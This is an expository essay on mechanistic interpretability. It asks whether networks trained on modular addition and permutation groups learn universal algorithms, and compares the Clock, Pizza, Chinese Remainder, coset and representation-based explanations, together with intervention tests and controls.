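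The sign recurred more consistently than any other component in these runs, and the networks usually learned it first. It appeared early even in small networks that never learned to answer new pairs. Some small networks that did succeed lost it late in training, apparently freeing capacity for a larger representation. Together with the ablations, this suggests that how often a component recurs is a poor guide to how much it contributes.

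### Why the result favours weak universality

In this experiment, the features are the representations, and the circuits are the weights that manipulate them. Strong universality therefore predicts that runs differing only in their seeds will learn the same representations. The S5 transformers instead split evenly between two different 4 × 4 representations.

The same three-step description fitted all the groups and both architectures, which supports weak universality. Averaged over seeds, the learned representations explained at least 93 percent of the variance in the input and output weights for every group. Deleting their products from the hidden layer made performance on the training data worse than guessing in every case. If some runs had needed a description unrelated to representations, that would have been evidence against weak universality.

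The fit was much weaker for the outputs. In the simpler networks, GCR's predictions explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the outputs for the two clock-like groups, but only 35 to 85 percent for the other five. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the gap to relu neurons, which can only approximate matrix multiplication and produce extra terms. That is plausible, but a different account of the algorithm could also explain the gap.

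They found only two of the six possible circuits in the first S5 network and needed many more runs to see the others, so they recommend that researchers repeat their analyses on many models. They still hope for something like the periodic table that Olah and colleagues had imagined, but it would list the possible parts without predicting which of them a given network contains.

The number of neurons can vary too. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer to add modulo 31. They measured how widely the outgoing weights were spread across these neurons with an effective neuron count, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the size of a neuron's outgoing weights. The count is 256 if all the neurons have equally large outgoing weights, and 1 if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights.

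Ordinary training with the Adam optimiser gave a count of about 154. When the researchers rescaled the learning signal to be equally strong for every neuron, the count rose to 254 and test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent. Both kinds of network passed the tests for the cosine-based computation, and neither showed signs of "pizza", an alternative procedure that uses the same circles. A sum of cosines fitted to their outputs on the training pairs classified every held-out pair correctly.

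The effective neuron count changed with the training method but hardly at all with the seed. Someone who retrained only with Adam would have found about 154 neurons every time and could easily have mistaken that number for a property of modular addition.

### Varying choices are not uniformly random

Chughtai and colleagues describe the choice of representations as somewhat arbitrary, but some representations appeared clearly more often than others in the 50 runs on S5.

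They had expected networks to prefer representations with smaller matrices. The results roughly followed that pattern, but matrix size couldn't explain why the standard representation was more common than standard-sign, which has matrices of the same size and performs better for a given total size of weights.

Wu and colleagues found a better predictor of how often runs learn a representation. Their account of these networks relies on sets of vectors that a representation's matrices only rearrange, and the predictor is the size of the smallest such set. That set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for standard-sign. A complete circuit needs one neuron for every pair of vectors, so it needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Ranking the representations of S5 by the size of their smallest set gives the same order as ranking them by how often the 50 runs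 learned them.

If neurons are the scarce resource, standard-sign should be more common in networks that have more of them. The four S5 transformers had 512 hidden neurons, compared with 128 in the simpler network, and two of them learned it. But four runs are very few, the architectures differ in other ways, and Chughtai and colleagues saw no clear effect when they varied the simpler network's hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons.

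The starting weights also matter, even when the task treats all the options alike. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied modular addition in networks whose random starting weights contain a trace of every frequency. Only three to five frequencies usually survive training. They fixed the starting embedding and varied the other starting weights and the training data, with 50 runs for each of ten embeddings. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and how often it survived was 0.85. When they raised one frequency's initial strength far above the others, it survived almost every time, so the relationship is causal. A frequency that seems to survive by chance when researchers compare seeds can therefore be fairly predictable from a single run's starting weights.

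A different training procedure can produce a different distribution. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks that train on every pair and whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying a relu. It proves that, from random starting weights, each neuron almost surely settles on a single representation and its mirror image. For groups where the order of combination doesn't matter, such as the clock, each neuron is equally likely to settle on any non-trivial representation.

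In experiments by He and colleagues on S4, the rearrangements of four objects, larger representations took up more neurons. They attribute this to an initial advantage that random starting weights give larger matrices. He and colleagues count neurons, while Chughtai and colleagues count runs in which a representation appears at all, so the apparently opposite skew on S5 does not necessarily conflict with this result. The first S5 network also had more neurons for the larger representation, 119 to 7.

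Runs can match in the way strong universality predicts even if each neuron picks its frequency uniformly at random. For example, a network that He and colleagues trained had 1,024 neurons and learned a group of 15 elements, which has only seven distinct frequencies once mirror images are paired. With random picks, each frequency would get about 146 neurons, and the chance that a run misses one would be negligible. Every run would therefore contain the same frequencies in nearly the same proportions, although no individual neuron's frequency would be predictable from one seed to the next.

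## If the details differ, is it one algorithm or several?

The modular-addition runs that Chughtai and colleagues compared used different frequencies but seemed to follow the same three steps, so it was natural to call them one algorithm. But the steps can differ too. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two procedures for modular addition that start from the same circles and then take different steps. Later papers argue that the two procedures are the same algorithm. Whether that is a discovery or only a change of description depends on what it takes for two networks to share an algorithm.

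### Two ways to add on a circle

Both procedures place every number on a circle. With modulus p and frequency k, the number a is at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. On a twelve-hour clock, where p = 12 and k = 1, consecutive hours are 30 degrees apart.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, as in the earlier example of 8 + 6, where they came to 420 degrees, the position of 2. The network stores coordinates and not angles, so it has to use identities such as

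cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb,

which multiply part of one input by part of the other. Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos w(a + b − c).

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, at 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is again the position of 2. For 1 + 1, the midpoint is at 30 degrees, and doubling gives 60. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line from 1 to 7, and doubling the angle sends both ends of that line to the same place. The regions closest to each answer's line look like slices of pizza.

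Averaging requires no multiplication, and absolute values are enough to approximate the doubling of the angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

The Pizza's weakness is that some midpoints lie close to the centre, where their direction is hard to read. Its score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

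The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It depends on how far apart the two inputs are:

| Sum | Hours between the inputs | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The inputs 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 9 and 3, and of 11 and 5. The three pairs have different sums, but a single Pizza can't distinguish them because they share a midpoint. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, so that inputs nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another.

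### When each procedure appears

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, and compared ordinary attention with constant attention, where every position always gets the same weight. With ordinary attention, the network calculates the attention weights from the inputs and then multiplies by them, which lets it multiply the inputs together.

They then examined one network of each type. In the network with constant attention, a small change to either input's embedding had almost the same effect on the outputs (99 percent similarity), as it should if the network uses only the sum of the two embeddings. In the network with ordinary attention, the similarity was 33 percent.

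They also deleted everything from the embeddings except one circle. Both networks had answered every sum correctly before the deletion. Afterward, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and it got every answer wrong when the inputs were certain distances apart. The Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its remaining outputs, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. In the ordinary-attention network, accuracy on one circle did not depend on the distance between the inputs.

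Zhong and colleagues next mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention mostly learned the Pizza, and those with more mostly learned the Clock. In wider networks, the switch from mostly Pizza to mostly Clock required more ordinary attention. They suggest that widening a network makes its linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel. The change from Pizza to Clock was gradual, which suggests that some networks used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

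These comparisons cover only networks whose embeddings formed clean circles, which were 34 percent of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The excluded networks had also solved the task perfectly.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

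On a twelve-hour clock, the relevant divisors are 3 and 4. The sum 8 + 6 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10, and only 2 is on both lists.

Each list is a coset, which here means a set of numbers evenly spaced around the clock. A neuron with frequency 3 can pick out the coset 2, 6, 10, because a quarter turn per hour puts all three numbers at the same point. But a prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, since every frequency puts all 59 numbers at different points.

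McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of neighbours on the circle for a given frequency. At frequency 5 on the twelve-hour clock, neighbours on the circle are five hours apart, so the nearest neighbours of 2 are 9 and 7, followed by 4 and 0.

Run A from the earlier example, which used frequencies 1 and 5, shows how this replaces the exact theorem. For the sum 8 + 6, frequency 1 favours the answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and frequency 5 favours 4, 9, 2, 7 and 0. Both sets contain 0, 2 and 4. Each frequency scores the middle of its set highest, so 2 has the highest total score.

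The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. A wrong answer scores close to the right one only if it lies near it on almost every circle, and each additional random frequency makes that less likely by a roughly constant factor. McCracken and colleagues estimate that, for a modulus n, slightly more than ln n random frequencies give the right answer at least an even chance of outscoring every wrong one by about 16 percent of the maximum score. That is five frequencies for modulus 59 and nine for modulus 4,999. The derivation uses several approximations, but the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow logarithmically over this range, for both prime and composite moduli.

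The one exception is networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which use all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. Adding a learned embedding or a second layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

Their main evidence comes from transformers with both kinds of attention and from multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks without attention. The networks had one to four layers, and the researchers trained ten from different seeds for each combination of settings. They then replaced every neuron's activity with fitted waves. In the first layer, each neuron got one wave for each of the two inputs, both at the same frequency. Under most settings, all ten networks kept perfect accuracy. The later layers of transformers also needed waves that depend on the sum a + b.

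They also offer an explanation for the embeddings that Zhong and colleagues excluded. A plot of one frequency against another shows a looping curve, even if the network contains two perfect circles. But this probably doesn't explain most of the exclusions, because the filter checked each axis separately and would have accepted a pure wave of any frequency.

### Does the Clock exist?

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from largely the same group, makes the stronger claim that networks with ordinary attention do not learn the Clock at all.

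They collected the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and studied the shape that their activity before the relu forms over all pairs of inputs. Each neuron has one wave for the first input and another for the second, and each wave peaks at some number. If the two peaks coincide in every neuron, the activity depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, and the shape is a disc made up of the Pizza's midpoints. If the peaks are unrelated, the shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the positions of the two inputs separate. The Clock would require a circle on which all pairs with the same sum share a point, and neurons of this kind can't produce that shape.

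The researchers measured the peaks in 703 networks of each of four designs. They also trained 100 networks of each design at each depth from one to three layers, and classified the shapes by counting their holes:

| Design | Usual shape in the first layer |
|---|---|
| MLP that adds the two embeddings | Disc |
| Transformer with constant attention | Disc |
| Transformer with ordinary attention | Disc |
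| MLP that receives the embeddings side by side | Torus |

Even the network that Zhong and colleagues published as their example of the Clock had a disc in this layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice."

Some of this agreement was inevitable, because an MLP that receives just the sum of two points on a circle can only form a disc. Agreement is informative in transformers with ordinary attention, because they could have multiplied the inputs, but most of their first-layer neurons evidently don't.

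Still, the two kinds of transformer differ. The test of how symmetrically the outputs respond to the two inputs found a large average difference, although some individual networks overlapped. A few first-layer neurons in the ordinary-attention transformers also respond to a + b directly, as the Clock requires. A disc in the first layer doesn't explain why, with only one circle, one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues tested failed at certain distances and the other didn't.

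Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the torus and the disc as one family because a torus can be flattened into a disc. But the torus only represents the two inputs, each as a point on a circle. Any network with circular embeddings starts with a torus, so we learn little about how a network adds from knowing that it belongs to this family.

### When a difference counts

Philosophers have debated the same problem about minds. As Polger recounts, Putnam thought it unlikely that hungry mammals, reptiles and molluscs all share one kind of brain state, since mammals have a cortex and reptiles don't. In 1974, Jerry Fodor extended the argument to every science above basic physics. He argued that if something a science studies has many physical realizations, no single physical kind can replace it. Computers were the favourite analogy, because the same "copy" command runs on very different hardware.

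The usual reply is that many of the supposed examples are not multiple realizations, because the realizers must differ in relevant ways and still realize the same thing. In one experiment, researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see. But the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro pointed out that they saw much worse than ordinary ferrets, so the function was not quite the same. He also noted that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of a visual cortex, so the two structures were not entirely different.

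Both objections apply to the Clock and the Pizza. When each uses a single circle, the Pizza fails on inputs that the Clock handles, much as the rewired ferrets see less well. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the network that supposedly ran a different procedure has much the same structure as the others.

McCracken and colleagues defend universality in another way, by accepting that the low-level circuits can differ but arguing that the networks share an algorithm one level up. This is a claim of multiple realization. A defender of universality can deny that a difference exists or call it an implementation detail, but can't do both for the same difference.

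Implementation details can also be useful evidence. McGrath and Russin extend their chess example to someone working out the rules by watching people play. The pieces in the front row all look the same, which is a good clue that they all move the same way.

### The danger of triviality

If researchers may choose any level of description, they can conclude either that the networks share one algorithm or that they have several. All networks that solve the task use the same algorithm if it is described only as adding modulo 59. At the other extreme, Sun and Toneva note that every circuit is a valid interpretation of itself, so every run could count as having its own algorithm.

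Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar worry about computation in general. If a physical system implements a program whenever someone can match its successive states to the program's states, then far too many systems implement far too many programs. David Chalmers replied that the match must also preserve the causal relations between the parts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this reply precise. Suppose we have a translation from the network's states to an algorithm's variables. The network implements the algorithm if changing the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

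A common test is the interchange intervention. The researcher records a component's activity on one input, inserts it while the network processes another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives a strict version, in which the network and the algorithm must agree for every pair of inputs.

Even this condition is trivial to meet if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task then passes the test in any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can still lead to every output.

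They also showed that a computer can learn such translations in practice. They tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible translation, a simple algorithm for the task correctly predicted the results of all the interventions, even in untrained models. Untrained models can't do the task, so the success must come largely from the translation.

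When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations and reflections, the algorithm matched the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly at the end of training, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's ability, as it should in a useful test. Rotations are also often enough to reveal an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues studied a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. They report that no grouping of individual neurons matched the expected algorithm, but that rotating a layer's activity revealed it. However, some small recurrent networks store information in ways that no linear map can separate, so a test restricted to rotations and reflections could miss a real algorithm in such a network.

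### A test for shared algorithms

Two runs can reasonably be said to share an algorithm, at a given level of description, only if that description predicts how both networks respond to interventions. The interventions should be ones whose results can't already be inferred from the networks' ordinary outputs. Researchers should also decide in advance how complicated the mapping between the description and each network's internals may be.

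In the XOR example, the description "outputs 1 when exactly one input is on" fits both networks. But it doesn't predict what happens if we record the second neuron's activity on (0, 1) and insert it while the network processes (1, 0). Network A's output stays at 1, because its second neuron is at zero for both inputs. Network B's output rises to 2, because both of its neurons are now active. Predicting these results requires a more detailed description of each network. Network A counts the inputs that are on, while network B detects two separate cases. Neither description fits both networks, so by this criterion they use different algorithms.

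Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm or two depends on what the researcher wants to predict. Suppose someone deletes all circles but one from a network that has computed 8 + 6 on a twelve-hour clock. Both formulas predict that the strongest wrong answers will be 1 and 3 if frequency 1 remains, and 7 and 9 if frequency 5 remains. These predictions don't follow from the fact that the network adds correctly, so the two procedures share something substantial. But only the Pizza should fail when the inputs are nearly opposite on the remaining circle. Zhong and colleagues found this difference when they isolated single circles, so at this finer level there are two algorithms, or at least two ends of a range.

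The evidence for the approximate Chinese Remainder account is mixed. Replacing neurons with fitted waves is a real intervention, and the networks kept their accuracy. But the waves closely matched the original activity, so this was not a severe test. The result also supports the claim about waves more than the claim about cosets. A wave with a single frequency is always positive on a run of neighbours, and by definition an approximate coset can be a run of any length up to the whole circle, so neurons that are waves automatically pick out approximate cosets.

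The account also makes no clear prediction about which frequencies a network will learn. With modulus 66, networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, and McCracken and colleagues counted this as strong evidence for their account. With modulus 91, they found no such preference in 100,000 runs and took this as strong evidence that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli. The prediction about the number of frequencies is riskier and so more valuable. A good further test would be to delete all the neurons of one frequency and check whether the wrong answers that become more likely are the ones the remaining circles favour. McCracken and colleagues deleted groups of neurons but reported only the effects on loss and accuracy.

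A test of sameness must also be able to find differences. On a toy task, Sun and Toneva's method distinguished algorithms that the researchers had designed to be different. It compares how similar two models' representations are under perturbation, so it doesn't require writing down either algorithm first. On the task with two named people, it put OpenAI's GPT-2 models in one group and the Pythia models in another, in line with earlier studies of their circuits.

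The criterion also gives a meaning to "relevantly different", the phrase the philosophical dispute depends on. A difference between two realizers is relevant if it changes the result of an intervention that someone wants to predict. For example, the second frequency is 5 in run A and 3 in run B. This difference hardly matters for explaining how a network adds 8 and 6, but it matters a great deal to someone who plans to delete frequency 1, because only run A would still get the answer right.

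## Can every run show the same pattern while the explanation of it is wrong?

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks multiply matrices, partly because they saw the same signs of it for every group and both architectures they tried. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues copied that setup and trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the groups of rearrangements of five and six objects. They saw much the same patterns in the weights and outputs, but concluded that the networks sort rearrangements into sets called cosets instead of multiplying matrices.

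### Following one card

The network receives two rearrangements of five cards in a row, in places 1 to 5, and must work out the result of doing one after the other. Of the 120 possible rearrangements, 24 leave the card in place 5 where it is. These form a subgroup, a subset that is itself a group. Another 24 move that card to place 1, and there are 24 each for places 2, 3 and 4. Each of these five sets is a coset of the subgroup. The evenly spaced sets of clock numbers in the Chinese Remainder example were also cosets.

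A coset neuron responds to one question about the combined rearrangement, such as whether the card that starts in place 5 ends in place 1. The answer depends on the place where the card sits between the two moves. The first move sends the card from place 5 to some place, and the second move fills place 1 from some place. The neuron adds one number for each:

| Place between the moves | First move sends the card here | Second move fills place 1 from here |
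|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

Suppose the first move swaps places 2 and 5, and the second swaps places 1 and 2. The first move sends the card in place 5 to place 2, which contributes −2. The second move fills place 1 from place 2, which contributes +2. The total is zero, and the card ends in place 1. If the first move leaves place 5 alone instead, the total is 4 + 2 = 6, and the card ends in place 5. The total is zero exactly when the first move sends the card to the place from which the second move fills place 1.

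The relu then turns negative totals into zero. An active neuron therefore means that the card is not in place 1, but an inactive one is ambiguous. Of the 25 equally likely combinations, 10 give a positive total, 10 a negative one and 5 zero, so when the neuron is inactive, the card is in place 1 only a third of the time. Stander and colleagues suggest that extra neurons with different values, such as the same numbers with their signs flipped, make up for the lost information. When such a neuron is active, its output weights favour the answers that put the card somewhere other than place 1. Twenty-five tests of this kind, one for each pairing of card and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement.

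Every network had at least a few neurons of this kind and at least two neurons for the sign, which sorts rearrangements into two cosets, even and odd. Many networks also used other subgroups, and the proportions varied between runs.

S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, so the researchers could compare every neuron with every subgroup. They summed the variance within each coset and divided it by the neuron's total variance. The ratio was below 1 for more than 99.2 percent of neurons, and below one millionth for most of those.

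They then deleted the neurons that scored 1 or more, and accuracy changed in only two of the 128 S5 networks, to 99 and 98 percent. This was a mild test because it removed about one neuron per network. A stricter threshold removed 24 of the 128 neurons from the median network, and at least three quarters of the networks still answered everything correctly.

### Why the same measurements fit both explanations

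The matrix explanation, GCR, predicts that the network scores each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹. For the standard representation of S5, this trace is the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place, minus 1.

Now suppose a network scores c by counting the card-and-place cosets that contain both ab and c, which is the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place. If they agree on two cards, the count is 2 and the trace is 1. If c is correct, the count is 5 and the trace is 4. The count and the trace always differ by 1, so a perfect correlation between the outputs and the traces doesn't show which score the network computes.

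The weights are just as ambiguous, because a researcher who tests them for the standard representation will find it in a coset neuron. The five numbers in each column of the table add up to zero, and any function of the card's destination with this property is a weighted sum of the entries of the standard matrices.

Even the product ρ(ab) would appear in the hidden layer. The neuron in the table has zero activity when the card ends in place 1, and an average activity of 2 when it ends anywhere else. This average depends only on ab, and it is a weighted sum of entries of ρ(ab) plus a constant. It accounts for 11.8 percent of the neuron's variance, close to the 11.3 percent that Chughtai and colleagues measured in their main network. The exact share depends on how the five numbers are spaced, so the close match is partly luck. But deleting this part of the activity from a full set of 25 such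 neurons would make the correct answer score lower than some wrong ones, so Chughtai and colleagues' ablation result fits the coset explanation too.

More runs would not have helped. If a positive result is equally likely under two explanations in every run, 128 positive results leave their relative odds unchanged, just as one does.

Some of the evidence does favour cosets. GCR doesn't predict that neurons will be constant on cosets. The output weights of neurons that track the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with about zero for neurons that track cosets of different but matching subgroups (card 1 and card 2, for example). Stander and colleagues also found circuits based on the ten symmetries of a pentagon that fell under one representation in some runs and another in others, although they behaved identically. Those runs learned the same thing only if we classify the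 circuits by cosets rather than representations.

### Interventions that didn't settle it

Stander and colleagues also tested the coset explanation by changing the S5 networks in three ways for which it predicts distinctive effects. Flipping the sign of both inputs' contributions should do little harm, because totals of zero stay at zero, but flipping only one should do severe harm, because the contributions no longer cancel. Replacing the relu with an absolute value should help, because a single neuron would then be inactive only when the card is in place 1. All three predictions were correct. The absolute value reduced the loss by a factor of about five million, which the researchers called a very strange property that GCR does not predict.

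Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, so the coset explanation can't apply to these networks.

| Change | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
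| Flip the sign of both contributions | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Flip the sign of one contribution | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace the relu with an absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |

The results go in the same direction in both groups because relu(t) = t/2 + |t|/2. In these networks, the t/2 terms cancel when the output layer adds up the neurons, so only the |t|/2 terms matter. Replacing the relu with |t| roughly doubles the outputs, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

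Doubling the outputs is enough to explain the huge drop in loss on S5. When the loss is this small, it is roughly a sum of one term for each of the 119 wrong answers, and doubling the outputs squares each term. A loss of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ would then fall to between 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 4 × 10⁻¹², depending on how evenly it is spread across the wrong answers, and the measured value is within that range.

The interventions had large effects, averaged over 128 networks, but a network with a different algorithm responds to them in the same way. The most surprising of the successful predictions was therefore not evidence for cosets in particular.

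### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues argued that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. The coset explanation doesn't specify which numbers a neuron should use, since many choices would cancel when the places match. It also barely constrains the output weights, and it leaves out the bias, a constant added to each output, which was large in practice.

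The missing structure is that all the neurons in a circuit use the same numbers. In the card example, each place between the moves has one number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4), and all 25 neurons share this list. The numbers come from measuring five vectors along one fixed direction. These vectors are evenly spaced in four-dimensional space, and the standard representation only rearranges them. Wu and colleagues call such a set of vectors a ρ-set.

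Sharing the numbers solves the problem of the ambiguous relu. Each candidate answer implies a place from which the second move would have to take each card. For the correct answer, this is always the place where the first move put the card. For a wrong answer, the two places differ for some cards. These mismatches only shuffle the same five numbers, so if one card's number goes down, another's must go up. The circuit adds up the increases and subtracts the total from the candidate's score, which lowers the score of every wrong answer and leaves the correct answer's score unchanged.

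For example, a candidate that mixes up the cards in places 1 and 2 between the moves has one increase of 2 and one decrease of 2, so it loses 2 points. It would lose 4 with an absolute value in place of the relu. If each neuron had its own numbers, all the differences for a wrong answer could be negative, and the relu would set them to zero.

To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues converted it into a proof about each network's accuracy:

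1. They build an idealised copy of the network, in which every neuron follows the explanation exactly.
2. They compute the margin by which the correct answer beats every other answer in the copy. The penalties depend only on how a candidate differs from the correct answer, so checking one pair of inputs is enough for all 14,400.
3. For each pair of inputs, they compute a limit on how far the real network's outputs can be from the copy's.
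4. They count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

A wrong explanation can make the guaranteed accuracy uselessly low, but it can't make the guarantee false. Checking every input directly would give the exact accuracy, so the explanation is only worth using if it makes the proof shorter. On average, the proofs took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input.

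The researchers trained 100 new networks on S5, and all were almost perfectly accurate. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of them. A similar proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. That isn't strong evidence against that explanation, because a low guarantee can also result from translating an explanation into a proof clumsily, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

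Their own explanation also failed to fit 45 of the 100 networks, and the proof guaranteed essentially nothing for these. The other 10 fitted the explanation but had guarantees below 95 percent. In some of the 45, neurons in the same circuit used different numbers. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had got stuck at a poor solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, as networks for modular addition seem to, but nobody has shown how they reach the right answers. The explanation did not fit 48 percent of the networks for S4 and 78 percent of those for A5, the even rearrangements of five objects.

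All the networks they examined nevertheless showed both of the earlier patterns. Each neuron's weights belonged to a single representation and were constant on cosets. A researcher who measured only these patterns would have found complete agreement between the runs and missed that no current explanation covers how almost half of them work.

### The same method in every run

This problem extends beyond group arithmetic, because using the same method of analysis on every run can give the same misleading result each time. Similarity scores therefore need a chance baseline, and explanations need a similar check, such as applying the method to a network where it should fail.

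For language models, an untrained network is an obvious candidate. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on several random versions of each model, such as the model before training and a copy with every weight replaced by noise of the same mean and variance.

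They then scored the SAEs with a standard automated procedure. A second language model reads passages of text in which one of the SAE's directions is active and writes a description of what activates it. The model then reads passages with certain words marked and uses the description to predict whether the marked words are the ones that activate the direction. High scores are supposed to mean that the SAE has found interpretable features.

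In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance in another control, where the trained model received fresh noise in place of each word, so the procedure doesn't give everything a high score. A random network still converts the same word into the same vector every time, so an SAE can find directions that respond to a single word, and these are easy to describe. High scores in fifty separately trained models would be weak evidence that training had produced the features, since fifty untrained models might score just as well.

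Heap and colleagues found that the gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models. The two also differed in how widely a direction's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the features become more abstract. In the random ones, most directions continued to respond to one or a few words. The untrained control therefore exposed a fault in the score researchers had chosen, but Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

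### Many explanations of one network

A control of this kind shows that a method can succeed where there is nothing to find. A method can also find many different explanations for the same trained network. Méloux and colleagues counted 85 perfect sub-networks in their small XOR network, with an average of about 536 possible assignments of logic gates for each.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that could implement them. They found 159 matches that passed every interchange intervention, with at least one for each algorithm. This is more troubling than the number of sub-networks because the two algorithms use different intermediate steps, while many of the sub-networks may differ by only a connection or two.

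As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training networks to compute several logic gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because these networks had less spare capacity. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. These results don't show how common the problem is in language models, which are too large for anyone to list all the possible circuits.

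Retraining can't remove this ambiguity, since each new network has its own set of competing explanations. Retraining can even hide the ambiguity. If a tool always returns the smallest circuit that passes the test, it may return similar circuits for many networks, and the agreement would partly reflect the tool's bias toward small circuits.

One response is that explanations don't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Engineers who can predict and control a particular network using one explanation may reasonably not care whether another would work equally well. But accepting this response means we can no longer infer that an explanation is correct because it keeps appearing across runs.

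### What survived the changes of theory

The best defence of recurrence is that the pattern was real, even though the first explanation of it had problems. Three teams trained their own networks on these groups and found weights that concentrate on single representations, which each new theory then had to account for. Stander and colleagues proved that counts of shared cosets can correlate with the traces in GCR, but acknowledged that they couldn't explain why each circuit settles on one representation when most subgroups involve several. Wu and colleagues then proved that a neuron's input weights have the form their theory requires exactly when they show both of the patterns found earlier, concentration on one representation and constancy on cosets. Together, these patterns considerably narrowed the search for an explanation.

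Later mathematical work by He and colleagues explains part of this agreement. They proved that training drives each neuron to a single representation and to a particularly simple form within it. Three matrices describe how a neuron uses the representation, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output. After training, each matrix has rank one, so a single pair of vectors determines it, and the output matrix is proportional to the product of the two input matrices. Wu and colleagues had already found the same relation by inspecting trained networks. This matrix multiplication is a fixed relation between a neuron's weights, whereas in GCR the network multiplies the matrices of the two inputs it receives. The proof holds for any finite group, but it keeps He and colleagues' earlier simplifications, such as neurons that square their inputs, and it idealises gradient descent.

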